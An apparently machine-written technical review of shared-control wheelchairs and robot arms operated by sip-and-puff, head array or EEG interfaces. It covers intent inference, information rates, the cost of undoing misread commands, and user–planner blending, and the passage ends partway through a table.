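# Correcting misread intent in wheelchairs driven by brain-computer interface, sip-and-puff or head array

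## Driving with few, slow and noisy commands, and the cost of undoing a mistake

People usually steer a powered wheelchair with a joystick, which conveys direction and speed together and lets them change both within a fraction of a second. According to Ezeh's *Shared Control for Wheelchair Interfaces*, a small but significant number of people cannot drive this way and need another control. Some suck and blow on a tube, some press the head against pads in the headrest, and some, so far mainly in research, use a brain-computer interface (BCI), which turns recorded brain activity into commands. Each of these is a low-bandwidth interface, meaning it passes few distinct commands, slowly or with frequent misreadings.

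Engineers have tried to make up for the missing detail with sensors and software that steer around obstacles or work out where the user is heading. But the software has to guess from the same limited commands, and when it guesses wrong, the user has only those commands to correct it with.

### The users and their interfaces

Many of these drivers have an injury to the spinal cord in the neck. *Challenges in clinical applications of brain computer interfaces* (Rupp, 2014) estimates that about 330,000 people in Europe live with spinal cord injury. Roughly 55% of people with such an injury have impaired arms as well as legs, and in about 8% the damage lies above the fourth cervical segment (C4) and removes shoulder, elbow and hand movement on both sides. Other drivers have cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling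 the muscles. *Power Wheelchair Non-Joystick Driving Methods Decision Making Tree* (Lange, 2017), a guide for clinicians, sorts clients by the movement they have left. A person with fair head control and little use of the limbs is a candidate for a head array, and a person with good mouth control but little other movement is a candidate for sip-and-puff.

A sip-and-puff control is a tube that the user sucks on or blows into. In the usual arrangement, a hard puff drives the chair forward, a hard sip reverses it, a soft puff turns it right and a soft sip turns it left. These commands work as switches, so a harder puff does not make the chair go faster. Changing speed requires switching to another driving profile, according to *Digital/Switched Drive Control Options* (2022), a guide from the wheelchair maker Quantum Rehab.

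The controller measures only air pressure, so someone has to set the threshold between hard and soft for each user. In Invacare's procedure for one of its controllers, the user puffs into the tube and a row of bars on the display lights up in proportion. The person doing the set-up moves the hard-puff mark to where the bars ended, then asks for another hard puff to check that the user reaches that level consistently. Next, they set the soft-puff mark low enough that the two are easy to tell apart. These marks work well only if the user can reproduce the same pressures later, and Rupp notes that not everyone with a very high injury can hold two distinct pressures over a sustained period. Permobil's *Alternative Drive Controls* (2021) likewise lists difficulty in telling hard from soft among the factors clinicians should consider. For clients with this difficulty, Lange suggests a hybrid in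 which any puff means forward, any sip means reverse, and head pads control turning.

Holding a hard puff the length of a corridor is tiring. Latch control avoids this by keeping the chair moving after one command until another command stops it. According to Lange, a second hard puff usually turns the latch on and a hard sip turns it off. On one Invacare model, latched driving is the preset, and soft puffs and sips make the moving chair veer right or left. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues class sip-and-puff as one-dimensional, since the user can't drive and turn at once, and as two-dimensional when forward motion is latched.

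The drawback of latching is that the chair keeps driving when it detects no signal from the user, whereas an unlatched chair stands still. Stopping a latched chair takes a command, which the interface can misread like any other. Permobil therefore requires an emergency stop switch within the client's reach for latched driving, Lange recommends considering a fibre-optic "kill switch", and Invacare mounts a switch on the mouthpiece for the lips to press. Invacare's manual also says that sip-and-puff is not the most manoeuvrable or intuitive method, and advises practising outdoors at first with an attendant present. One participant in the study by Loke and colleagues, a 64-year-old man with a complete C4 injury who drove by sip-and-puff every day, still reported trouble with the position of the tube, blocked filters, places with people in them and reversing.

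A head array typically has three to five proximity switches in the headrest, which respond without any force when something conductive, such as the head, comes near. The pad behind the head drives the chair forward and the side pads turn it. Reversing takes a separate action, such as a quick tap on the rear pad or the use of another switch that swaps forward and reverse. At least one product includes a switch that turns the array off so that the user can lean back without moving the chair. A user who slides out of position may be unable to reach the pads. Some newer arrays, including the one that Loke and colleagues used, add a proportional response. The head-array driver in their study, also a man with a complete C4 injury, named rough ground and kerbs among his difficulties, along with the mental fatigue of driving safely among people and objects.

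BCIs are an option for people who cannot rely on either breath or head movement. Apart from brain implants, the BCIs considered here record the EEG, the electrical brain activity measurable at the scalp. Most wheelchair work uses one of two kinds of EEG signal.

The P300 is a brain response that occurs about 300 ms after a rare stimulus the person is attending to. A P300 selection system flashes a set of options repeatedly in random order while the user concentrates on one, perhaps by counting its flashes. Software then picks the option whose flashes drew the strongest response. In the wheelchairs that Rupp reviewed, the options were destinations. A selection took about 10 seconds, and the chair then drove itself to the chosen place. Rupp doubted that a control that reads the user's wishes only at set moments suits a moving vehicle. The stimuli can also be tactile. Kaufmann, Herweg and Kübler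 (2014), in *Toward brain-computer interface based wheelchair control utilizing tactually-evoked event-related potentials*, placed tactile stimulators on the thighs, abdomen and lower neck to stand for left, right, forward and backward, which leaves the user's eyes free to watch the surroundings. Eleven of their 15 participants completed a course in a virtual wheelchair.

Motor imagery works without flashes. The user imagines moving a hand or foot, and EEG rhythms over the motor areas, at roughly 8–12 and 18–26 Hz, weaken much as they do during a real movement. Imagining the right hand weakens them mostly on the left side of the head, so software can tell right from left. The user can start at any time, which suits driving, but training may take months, according to Mao, Li and colleagues (2017) in *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems*. It is also difficult to recognise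 when the user wants nothing at all, which Rupp calls the zero-class problem. On a wheelchair, this makes it hard to know when the default should apply. According to *Feasibility of Embodied Dynamics Based Bayesian Learning for Continuous Pursuit Motion Control* (2025), most systems still map the decoded imagery to only a small set of predefined commands.

An error-related potential (ErrP) is an EEG response that appears when a person perceives a mistake, their own or a machine's. It could let a user correct the system without deliberately sending a command. Cruz has used ErrPs this way to change or confirm a system's decisions, but detectors miss some real errors and flag some correct actions as errors.

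Rupp estimated that fewer than 5% of BCI studies had involved people who really need a BCI, and the obstacles he lists affect these people most. An experienced therapist needs up to 15–20 minutes to fit a cap with eight gel electrodes, and a ventilator can disturb the EEG enough to make a BCI unusable.

### Shared control and goal inference

A user cannot steer a wheelchair through a doorway with one uncertain command every few seconds. The usual solution is shared control, in which the user's commands and the chair's software together determine the motion. For example, the user signals left, and the software finds the opening, slows for a person in the way and completes the turn. The autonomy is the part of the software that chooses or changes the motion.

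How much the software must know about the user's wishes depends on how the two share control. Sinyukov and Padır, in *A novel shared position control method for robot navigation*, distinguish shared steering control from shared position control. In shared steering control, the user's commands are directions, which the software corrects for obstacles. In shared position control, the commands only identify a destination, and the chair does all the driving. Steering keeps the user busy until arrival and makes it hard to stop at an exact spot. Position control frees the user during the trip, but in its simple forms the chair stands still until the destination has been identified.

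Goal inference means working out the user's destination, or next manoeuvre, from their commands. The software gives every candidate a probability and revises the probabilities as commands come in. In Sinyukov and Padır's method, the candidates are all the free squares on a map. The screen shows the map in, say, four coloured regions, and the user selects the colour covering their destination. Suppose that each region starts with a probability of 25% and that the interface reads 90% of selections correctly, with its errors spread evenly. After one selection, the region the interface registers has a probability of 90% and each of the others 3.3%. The software then redraws the regions so that each again holds about a quarter of the total probability, and the user makes another selection. If a selection is misread, the true destination keeps a small probability, which later selections can raise.

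The chair does not have to wait for certainty. Within the area it can reach before the next command, it looks for the point A with the smallest expected remaining distance,

C(A) = Σ d(A, Bᵢ) · p(Bᵢ),

where d is the length of the shortest obstacle-free path from A to the square Bᵢ and p is the current probability that Bᵢ is the goal. If two rooms at the far end of a corridor are equally probable, the chair sets off down the corridor, because that brings both closer. Sinyukov and Padır ran the method on a real robotic wheelchair as well as in simulation. The simulated users always picked the correct region, however, so the simulations show how the method copes with a noisy interface and leave open how it copes with a user who misjudges the map.

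Such a chair can make two kinds of error. In a command error, the interface registers a different command from the one the user meant to give. For example, the user sips softly to turn left, but the controller registers a hard sip and the chair reverses. In a goal error, the autonomous software acts on a different destination or manoeuvre from the one the user wants. If there is both a desk and a doorway on the left, the controller may correctly register a soft sip as left, but the chair drives through the doorway when the user wanted the desk.

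Command errors are easy to measure. Sinyukov and Padır describe the interface by a matrix whose rows are the intended commands and whose columns are the detected ones, filled in by repeated trials. Such a matrix can't capture goal errors, because they depend on the building and on the software's assumptions about the user. A single error can be both kinds, as when a P300 system misreads the user's choice of destination and the chair sets off with the wrong goal.

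### How much one command conveys

The standard measure of what a selection conveys is the number of bits,

B = log₂N + P·log₂P + (1 − P)·log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)],

where N is the number of options and P the probability that the interface reads the selection correctly. A perfect selection conveys log₂N bits, and the other two terms subtract what errors take away. With four options and no errors, B is 2 bits. At 90% accuracy it is 2 − 0.137 − 0.491, or about 1.37 bits. At 70% it is 2 − 0.360 − 0.997, or about 0.64 bits, so a drop of 20 percentage points in accuracy costs more than half the information. At 25%, which is chance, B is zero.

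The formula assumes that the options are equally probable and that errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. A breath interface probably violates the second assumption, because a soft puff is much easier to mistake for a hard puff than for a sip. If the only possible errors were between soft and hard versions of the same breath, 90% accuracy would convey 1.53 bits, and software designed for this error pattern could use the extra information.

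Published rates for EEG interfaces are low. Rupp gives about 10 bits per minute as typical for the P300, 4 for motor imagery with two classes, and 12 for a related method in which the user looks at lights flickering at different frequencies. At 1.37 bits a selection, 10 bits per minute is about one selection every 8 seconds, close to the 10 seconds he reports for choosing a destination. He also reports that, without training, 73% of people reach 90–100% accuracy with a P300 system. With motor imagery, only 6% do, and 81% stay below 80% accuracy.

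These figures date from 2014, and P300 systems have since reduced some of their overhead. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Plug-and-Play P300-Based BCI With Zero-Training Application*, eliminated both calibration and repeated flashes and reached 85.2% accuracy in real time. Their participants operated a household-type connected device, where a wrong selection matters much less than in a wheelchair.

Sip-and-puff is quicker. If we assume, for comparison, that a user gives one command a second and the controller reads 90% of them correctly, the formula gives 82 bits per minute. But in *The Tongue Enables Computer and Wheelchair Control*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2013) tested people with spinal cord injury who already knew sip-and-puff, and found that they performed up to three times better with a tongue-operated interface.

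Designers restrict what the user can ask for because specifying an arbitrary goal takes too long at these rates. The map in Sinyukov and Padır's simulations measured 500 by 370 squares of 10 cm. Selecting one square takes log₂(185,000), or about 17.5 bits, and somewhat less if squares occupied by walls are excluded. This takes a minute and three quarters at 10 bits per minute, and more than four minutes at 4 bits per minute. Sinyukov and Padır therefore call an interface low-throughput when conveying the goal takes about as long as driving there.

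### The cost of undoing a mistake

Bit rate treats a wrong letter in a typing program and a wrong turn at a junction as the same loss. But a wrong turn in a moving wheelchair becomes harder to undo with every second before the chair stops. The undo cost is the time, distance and effort needed to cancel a wrong action and return to the point where the user made the choice. A simple model shows which factors determine it.

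Let the user need r seconds to notice that the chair is doing the wrong thing. Each attempt to stop it then takes t seconds and succeeds with probability p. Call the expected time from the first attempt to a successful one E. Every attempt costs t, and with probability 1 − p the user is back where they began, so E = t + (1 − p)E, which gives E = t/p. The expected time to stop is therefore

D = r + t/p,

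and a chair moving at speed v covers a distance of v·D in the meantime. The table works this out for a chair moving at 0.5 m/s. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Stop command through | r | t | p | Expected time to stop | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 1 s | 0.3 s | near 1 | 1.3 s | 0.65 m |
| Breath, latched chair | 1 s | 1 s | 0.8 | 2.25 s | 1.1 m |
| BCI | 1 s | 5 s | 0.8 | 7.25 s | 3.6 m |

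Some stops take much longer than the average. With the BCI, the chair stops after 6 seconds and 3 m in 80% of cases, after 11 seconds and 5.5 m in another 16%, and after at least 8 m in the remaining 4%. The model also makes the interface look better than it is by treating attempts as independent, because a blocked filter or a tired user will spoil several in a row.

Since the average time to stop is t/p, a faster stop command can be better even if it is less reliable. A BCI that needs 3 seconds per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time stops the chair 1.25 seconds sooner on average than one that needs 5 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time. A failed attempt to stop wastes only a few seconds, while a misread destination starts a wrong trip, so there is a case for reading destinations slowly and carefully and stop commands quickly. False alarms, which stop the chair when the user did not want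 to stop, limit how quickly stop commands can be read.

Stopping is only part of the undo cost. Suppose that the autonomy can drive the chair back by itself at the same speed, which takes another D seconds, and that the user then makes a new selection, which takes s seconds and comes out right with probability q. If it comes out wrong, the whole business starts again. The same reasoning as before gives an expected undo time of

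U = (2D + s)/q.

With the BCI values from the table and a selection time of 10 seconds, U is about 27 seconds at q = 0.9 and 35 seconds at q = 0.7. A joystick user, who reverses course and pushes the stick another way, needs about 3 seconds. Multiplying U by the chance of an error gives the average time lost per selection, which is 2.7 seconds at 90% accuracy and 10.5 seconds at 70%, about as long as the selection itself. The fall from 90% to 70% roughly halves the bits per selection and roughly quadruples the time lost to mistakes.

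Real chairs will depart from this in both directions. A user on the way to the wrong room may not notice until the chair passes the right one, so r can be far more than a second, though no time is lost on any stretch of corridor that the two routes share. The trip back can be worse than the trip out if the user has to drive it. The sip-and-puff driver in Loke and colleagues' study reported reversing as one of his difficulties, and they left sustained reverse driving out of his tests because it was not reasonable with that interface.

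### Where a design can intervene

A design can act on these costs at four points, and each choice also shifts some authority between the user and the machine.

Better breath thresholds or a better EEG classifier make misread commands rarer and the remaining mistakes easier to undo. They don't help when the wheelchair reads a command correctly but infers the wrong goal from it.

The chair can ask before moving. Sinyukov and Padır mention a speech-controlled wheelchair whose software could either ask the user a question or drive. A question catches both kinds of error while the chair is still at the point of choice, but it takes the user's time even when the guess was right. In the model above, if the question takes c seconds and the user's answer always gets through, asking saves time on average only when c is less than (1 − q)·2D. With the BCI values, that limit is 1.45 seconds at 90% accuracy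 and 4.35 seconds at 70%. Answering with a quick switch takes well under either limit, while answering through the same 5-second BCI exceeds both. Asking through the BCI may still be worthwhile where a wrong start would be dangerous.

The system can accept a veto while the chair is moving. A veto is a user signal that rejects what the autonomy proposes or is doing. With this approach the chair sets off without delay, and the outcome depends on r, t and p. Users who can reach a separate stop switch can veto with that, and a faster BCI signal or an ErrP might work for those who cannot.

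The chair can also avoid guessing the user's goal. Loke and colleagues designed their system to leave the user's command unchanged unless obstacles or drop-offs make it unsafe, and then to choose a safer heading close to the one the user gave. Because the system doesn't infer a destination, it can't take the user to the wrong room by guessing wrong. It can still act on a misread breath, though. If the controller mistakes a soft puff for a hard one and the way ahead is clear, the chair goes forward.

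## Sip-and-puff: telling the intended breath from the measured one

On a sip-and-puff device, a typical command error is a soft puff that registers as a hard one. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) describes software that estimates which breath the user meant, then blocks or replaces the measured one. Participants tested it by steering a simulated point robot on a screen, not a wheelchair. In later work from the same laboratory, people with spinal cord injury used a version of the software to control a robot arm.

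A record of how often one person's soft puffs register as hard ones is useful for a wheelchair too, because the user's breath and the tube are the same whatever machine they control. The software's prediction of what the user will want next does not carry over to a wheelchair, because in the simulation it came from a path fixed in advance. Argall's *Interface Aware Intelligence for Robot Teleoperation and Autonomy* names a shared-control wheelchair with a joystick, head array or sip-and-puff as an application, but the laboratory's wheelchair study by Loke and colleagues took another approach and changed only unsafe commands.

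### Why breath commands go wrong

Gopinath and colleagues blame the high rate of unintended commands partly on using one tube both to move the machine and to switch control modes. Four breaths are too few to move a machine in every direction, so designers divide the directions into modes. In each mode, soft breaths move the machine along one dimension, and hard breaths switch to another mode. If the user puffs too hard, the mode changes, and the next soft puff moves the machine in a direction the user did not want.

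Breath is also hard to regulate, and fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw make it harder. But this difficulty may matter less than the small number of commands. In a pilot study, the group compared a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff on two computer games, then limited the joystick and head array to the commands a sip-and-puff offers. The joystick and head array then did worse than before, and performance became similar across the three interfaces. A head array that works as a few switches may therefore need the same kind of help as a sip-and-puff.

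### From the action wanted to the breath measured

In the model, a user who wants an action a, such as moving forward, chooses an intended breath φᵢ to produce it. The sensor then registers a measured breath φₘ, which is all the software can observe.

The user may choose the wrong breath, for example by forgetting which way a hard sip switches the mode. Gopinath and colleagues describe how often this happens with the probability p(φᵢ | a), which they call the user's internal model. The user may also choose the right breath but produce it badly. The distortion model, p(φₘ | φᵢ), covers this second kind of error. The researchers measure both for each person, because one user may confuse hard and soft puffs while another forgets which breath does what.

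Bayes' theorem combines the two into a probability for each action, given the measured breath:

p(a | φₘ) = η · p(a) · Σ p(φₘ | φᵢ) · p(φᵢ | a).

The sum runs over the four possible intended breaths, and η scales the results so they add up to one. The term p(a) is the probability of each action before the breath arrives, given where the robot is and what the user is trying to do.

The software takes the most probable action and looks up the correct breath for it. If that matches the measured breath, the command goes through. If it doesn't, the software computes the entropy of the probabilities, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally probable. If the entropy is above a set threshold, the measured breath still goes through. If it is below, the software intervenes in one of two ways. Filtered assistance blocks the measured breath, so nothing moves and the mode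 stays the same. Corrective assistance replaces it with the breath the software looked up.

### A soft puff read as a hard one

Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward, a soft sip moves it back, and hard breaths switch to the next or previous mode. The robot is in the right mode and its goal is straight ahead. The user means to give a soft puff but blows too hard, and the sensor registers a hard puff.

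Assume that this user's distortion model gives a hard-puff reading for 85% of intended hard puffs, 20% of soft puffs, 2% of hard sips and 1% of soft sips. Assume also that the user picks the right breath for an action 91% of the time and each wrong one 3% of the time. If the user wants to move forward, the probability of a hard-puff reading is

0.91 × 0.20 + 0.03 × (0.85 + 0.02 + 0.01) ≈ 0.208.

The same calculation gives 0.780 if the user wants the next mode. The table shows the result for two expectations, one that strongly favours moving forward and one with no preference. All inputs are illustrative.

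| Action wanted | Correct breath | Chance of a hard-puff reading | Expected beforehand | After the reading | After the reading, with no prior preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | Soft puff | 0.208 | 94% | 91.8% | 19.3% |
| Next mode | Hard puff | 0.780 | 2% | 7.3% | 72.3% |
| Previous mode | Hard sip | 0.050 | 2% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Move back | Soft sip | 0.041 | 2% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

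With the strong expectation, the software infers that the user wanted to move forward. The entropy is about 0.46 bits out of a possible 2, which is low enough for the software to act under a moderate threshold. Filtered assistance keeps the robot still, so the user has to puff again, while corrective assistance moves it forward as the user wanted.

If moving forward and switching to the next mode were equally likely beforehand, the software accepts the hard puff as genuine. For this user, it overrules a hard puff only if moving forward was at least 3.7 times as probable as switching modes. Correcting a misread breath therefore requires knowing how likely each command was beforehand, as well as the user's pattern of errors.

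### The study with ten participants

Before testing people, the group ran the software with simulated users whose errors they could set. The simulated users needed the fewest steps with corrective assistance, more with filtered assistance and the most with no assistance. These differences shrank as the simulated users chose the wrong breath more often, so the researchers trained their human participants on the mapping from breaths to commands before testing them.

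Gopinath and colleagues then recruited ten participants and report no injuries or diagnoses for them. In the first phase, participants learned which breath produced which action, then saw pictures of actions and had five seconds to select the breath for each. They repeated this until they reached a minimum proficiency. In the second phase, the screen showed the name of a breath, such as "soft puff", and participants had five seconds to produce it, with no feedback. These answers supplied the data for the two personal models.

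In the third phase, participants moved the point robot along a path shown on the screen, controlling horizontal movement, vertical movement or rotation one at a time. Each trial began in the wrong mode and had a 50-second limit. The researchers asked participants to finish promptly with as few mode switches as possible. Each participant completed 12 trials with filtered assistance, 12 with corrective assistance and 12 with no assistance, for 360 trials in all.

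Corrective assistance gave the shortest times, the most successful trials and the smallest final distance from the goal. It also significantly lowered scores on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Successful trials took the minimum of five mode switches with either kind of assistance, and up to three times as many without assistance.

Filtered assistance was the slowest condition, slower even than no assistance. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that this was because users repeated a wrong mode switch and the software blocked it each time. Without assistance, repeating the mistake could still work, because with three modes, two switches in one direction reach the same mode as one in the other. Participants nevertheless rated filtered assistance as easier and more efficient than no assistance. The group proposes the filtered version for training, since users have to produce the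 right breath themselves, and the corrective version for people whose skill has stopped improving.

These results come from favourable conditions, because the software had the path and could estimate p(a) well at every moment. A wheelchair that had such good information about its user's route could drive the route itself. The study shows that the method can correct command errors when the goal is known, but it doesn't show how well the method works when the software also has to infer the goal.

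### The robot arm and users with spinal cord injury

In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2024), Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall removed the need to know the path. Their system lets a user control a seven-joint robot arm with a sip-and-puff. A journal account, *Task-agnostic and interface-aware handling of unintended interface operation for robot arm teleoperation*, appeared in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in October 2025. The procedure and figures below come from the 2024 conference paper.

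The software calculates where the measured command would take the arm's hand. If the movement would cause no collision with known objects, the command goes through unchanged, even if the breath was a mistake. If it would cause a collision, the software treats the breath as unintended, sets the probability of that action to zero and gives the other actions equal starting probabilities. It then raises the probability of the user's previous action if that action was a movement or came very recently, and lowers it after a long pause. Finally, it applies the two personal models as before and replaces the breath if the entropy is low enough.

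If the entropy is too high, the software blocks the breath, whereas the 2020 version let an uncertain breath through. Blocking makes sense here because the breath would cause a collision. But the threshold is loose, at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If four actions had probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the entropy would be 0.84, and the software would replace the breath with a guess that is wrong half the time.

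Two people with spinal cord injuries in the neck tested the system. One was a 40-year-old woman who had driven a powered wheelchair by joystick every day for 20 years. The other was a 58-year-old man who did not use a powered wheelchair but enjoyed video games. Each used the arm to take a cup from a shelf and put it down in a confined space, twice with assistance and twice without.

| Participant | Assistance | Successful runs | Collisions | Mode switches | Time (s) | Workload score |
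|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 40 | None | 2 of 2 | 0, 2 | 34, 49 | 119, 167 | 52.3 |
| Woman, 40 | On | 2 of 2 | 0, 0 | 33, 61 | 124, 149 | 49.5 |
| Man, 58 | None | 1 of 2 | 5, 6 | 135, 126 | 455, 528 | 8.8 |
| Man, 58 | On | 1 of 2 | 0, 0 | 171, 206 | 350, 351 | 8.6 |

Collisions fell from 13 to none, but a simpler system that blocked every command heading for a collision might have done the same, and the study did not test one. Completion times are better evidence of whether the inference helped. The man finished about 29% faster on average, which Nejati Javaremi and colleagues attribute to automatic mode corrections, while the woman's times barely changed. The man's mode switches rose by 44%, and the researchers could not tell whether these were useful corrections or wrong guesses. With two people and two runs per condition, none of these differences is reliable.

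The personal models were also harder to build than in the simulation. The test of the woman's internal model confused her and produced noisy data. The researchers concluded that such tests should resemble real use of the robot more closely.

Loke and Argall (2025), in *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*, infer the intended breath from the interface signal instead. They trained a recurrent neural network to recognise how a user's sips and puffs develop over time. In a study where people with spinal cord injury controlled a robotic arm, the network reduced collisions, and participants preferred it to unassisted control for ease and intuitiveness. Because the network needs no information about the robot or the task, it is the easiest of these designs to move to a wheelchair.

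### When the user meant the breath

In the numerical example, the user puffed hard by mistake. If the user has instead changed their mind and puffs hard on purpose to switch modes, the sensor registers the same hard puff, the calculation gives the same result and the robot still moves forward. If the 94% expectation is accurate, this error will follow about 7% of the hard-puff readings at this point. If the expectation is wrong because the user now wants to go elsewhere, the error will happen every time.

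If the software blocks a breath that the user meant, the breath is wasted. If it instead replaces a correctly read breath with a different command, the wheelchair makes a movement that the user never asked for and has to undo. The software then checks the corrective breath against the same expectation that caused the error.

Repeating the breath doesn't help either, because the 2020 algorithm evaluates each one separately. Repetition would help if the software started each evaluation from the probabilities it calculated for the previous breath. With the numbers above, and assuming that misreadings are independent, a second hard puff would lower the probability that the user wants to move forward from 92% to 77%. A third would lower it to 47%, against 53% for switching modes, and the software would switch modes.

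In a latched wheelchair, the breath that stops the chair would need to be exempt from correction. The stopping times in the previous section assumed that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If the software assigns a low probability to stopping, it could block every attempt for the same reason, and the chair would keep going. An unwanted stop usually delays the user by a few seconds, so letting every stop command through is safer.

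The study with ten participants was not designed to reveal this problem. Participants had to follow a given path with as few switches as possible, so any other command was a mistake by definition. The two arm users had more freedom and perceived the robot as obstructive. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues attribute this to cautious safety rules and an incomplete understanding of the assistance, and recommend cues that show users what the robot is doing. But a cue does not let users insist on a command. The rule that any collision must be unintended could also be wrong, since a wheelchair user who pushes a door open with the footrest means to touch it.

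### Choosing the mode that reveals the goal

The software can correct commands more reliably when it has better evidence of where the user is heading. In separate work, the laboratory has tried to get that evidence by creating situations in which the user's next command will be informative. Suppose a robot arm has two cups in front of it, one to the left and one to the right. Reaching forward brings the hand closer to both, so the software can't use that movement to infer which cup the user wants, but it can use a sideways movement.

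Gopinath and Argall (2017), in *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation*, introduced the idea, and Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, developed it. The user can ask for help, and the software switches to the control mode in which their movements will best separate the possible goals. To choose it, the software simulates a movement each way along every dimension k and updates the probability of each goal. It then scores the dimension by

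D = w · (Γ · Λ · Ω) + (1 − w) · Υ.

Here Γ is the highest goal probability after a short movement, Λ is the sum of the differences between every pair of probabilities, and Ω is the gap between the two highest. Υ measures how quickly the probabilities would diverge if the movement continued. The weight w was 0.5. The software adds the scores for both directions of every dimension in a mode, then picks the mode with the highest total.

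Suppose that, with the two cups, moving sideways would make the probabilities 80% and 20%. The product in brackets would then be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.288. Moving forward would leave the probabilities at 50% each and make the product zero, so the software would switch to the sideways mode.

*Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022) describes a pilot study in which eight people tested this assistance, using a joystick and a head array for a reaching task and a pouring task. The assistance significantly reduced the number of button presses, and it helped more with the more limited interface and the more complex task. Participants mostly asked for it early in a run, when the software had the least information about the goal.

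*Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, by Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, combined this approach with the breath models, again on a simulated point robot with a sip-and-puff. The software updates its goal probabilities after every breath, so it has the memory that the earlier correction algorithm lacked. The updates allow for both wrongly chosen and badly produced breaths. The software can move the robot as well as switch the mode. It looks for the nearby position and mode in which the next measured breath should give the most information about the goal, with a penalty for distance from the probable goals.

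The user and the software take turns controlling the robot. When the user gives no command for about 1.5 to 2 seconds, the software takes over. It moves the robot to the informative position if the goal is uncertain, and towards the goal otherwise. In the comparison condition, the software always moved the robot towards the most probable goal.

Nine participants completed 432 trials. With the informative moves, they switched modes less often, took fewer turns, spent a smaller share of the time operating the robot and finished sooner. The success rate was 93%, against 90% in the comparison condition, and workload scores did not differ significantly. Participants thought the software identified their goal faster with the informative moves, but they rated the comparison condition as more effective at helping them move towards it, perhaps because an informative position may lie off the direct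 route.

This matters more in a wheelchair, where every such move also moves the user. After a two-second pause, the design also hands control to the software instead of stopping the machine, and the user cannot interrupt until the robot reaches its target. Someone who paused for breath in a chair built this way would need a separate switch to stop it.

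## Sip-and-puff and head-array wheelchairs: blending with a planner, or changing only unsafe commands

The two designs in this section leave the measured command alone and change the resulting movement, whereas breath-correction software changes the command before the machine acts on it. The first design continuously blends the user's command with the output of a planner, a program that computes safe movements from sensor readings. The second, REACT, by Loke and colleagues, changes the movement only when the command is unsafe. Able-bodied volunteers tested the first in a simulator, and four wheelchair users tested REACT in a hospital.

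### Averaging the user and the planner

Wheelchair researchers have widely adopted linear blending, according to Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*. The software takes a weighted average,

u = Kₕ·uₕ + Kᵣ·uᵣ, with Kₕ + Kᵣ = 1,

where uₕ is the velocity the user commands, uᵣ is the velocity the planner recommends, and Kₕ and Kᵣ are their shares. A velocity here means a forward speed and a turning rate, and the formula averages both.

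Designs differ mainly in how they set the shares. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces* (2017), gave the planner the share

α = e^(−C·clearance)

and the user the rest. Clearance runs from 0 next to an obstacle to 1 in open space, and the researchers chose C so that the planner had a very high degree of control near obstacles. If C were 3, for example, the planner's share would be 5% in open space, 22% at half clearance and 74% at a tenth.

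The average of two safe movements can be unsafe. Suppose a pillar is straight ahead. The user signals right, which the chair registers as a turn of 0.4 radians per second (about 23 degrees per second). The planner has found a slightly better route on the left and recommends turning left at the same rate. If the chair gives the two commands equal weight, they cancel out and it drives at the pillar. Trautman argues that changing the weights doesn't solve this. If the planner's weight is much larger, it overrides a safe choice by the user, and if the user's weight is much larger, the user gets no help.

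Under linear blending, if the chair pulls left, a joystick driver can move the stick further right until the average of their command and the planner's is what they want. A sip-and-puff driver's commands have a fixed strength, so the driver can only stop or give a different command. Carlson, Monnard and colleagues, who studied a wheelchair driven by two buttons, add in *Evaluation of Proportional and Discrete Shared Control Paradigms* that users of such devices may also be unable to time their commands precisely. Linear blending gives a late puff the same weight as a timely one.

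### Choosing among the planner's own movements

Trautman's alternative is probabilistic shared control, which treats both the user's wish and the planner's recommendation as uncertain. In the version that Ezeh and colleagues built, the software looks for the pair of velocities uₕ and uᵣ with the highest value of

ψ(uₕ, uᵣ) · p(uₕ | z) · p(uᵣ),

where z is the measured command. The term p(uₕ | z) is the probability that the user wants uₕ, given that command. The term p(uᵣ) is the planner's score for a movement that the chair can make in the next moment without a collision. The coupling factor ψ = exp[−(uₕ − uᵣ)² / 2γ] falls as the two velocities move apart, and a larger γ tolerates more disagreement. The chair then executes uᵣ. Because uᵣ is always one of the planner's own movements and never an average, the chair is as safe as its planner. Trautman proves that linear blending is the special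 case in which the user and the planner each have only one option in mind.

The planner scores each movement by how well it points the chair towards a goal, how far it stays from obstacles and how fast it is. The goal is a point 1 m away in the direction the user signalled, so neither blending method in this study guesses a destination.

Ezeh and colleagues also had to infer the user's intended direction from on/off commands. Their sip-and-puff and head array could signal only eight directions. If the user signalled a turn, the software treated nearby directions as acceptable too, using a bell curve of width σ centred on the measured direction. The curve was wider for the sip-and-puff than for the head array because the sip-and-puff is harder to use. If the user signalled straight ahead or straight back, the software treated only that exact direction as intended, because allowing a range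 had made the chair turn when the user clearly wanted to go straight.

The width of the curve affects who gets their way. For any movement uᵣ, we can work out the uₕ that fits it best, and the value to maximise becomes

p(uᵣ) · exp[−(uᵣ − z)² / 2(γ + σ²)].

The table applies this to the pillar. The user signals a right turn of 0.4, and the planner excludes going straight. All the numbers are illustrative.

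| Planner's movement | Planner's score | Value when γ + σ² = 0.1 | Value when γ + σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Right at 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

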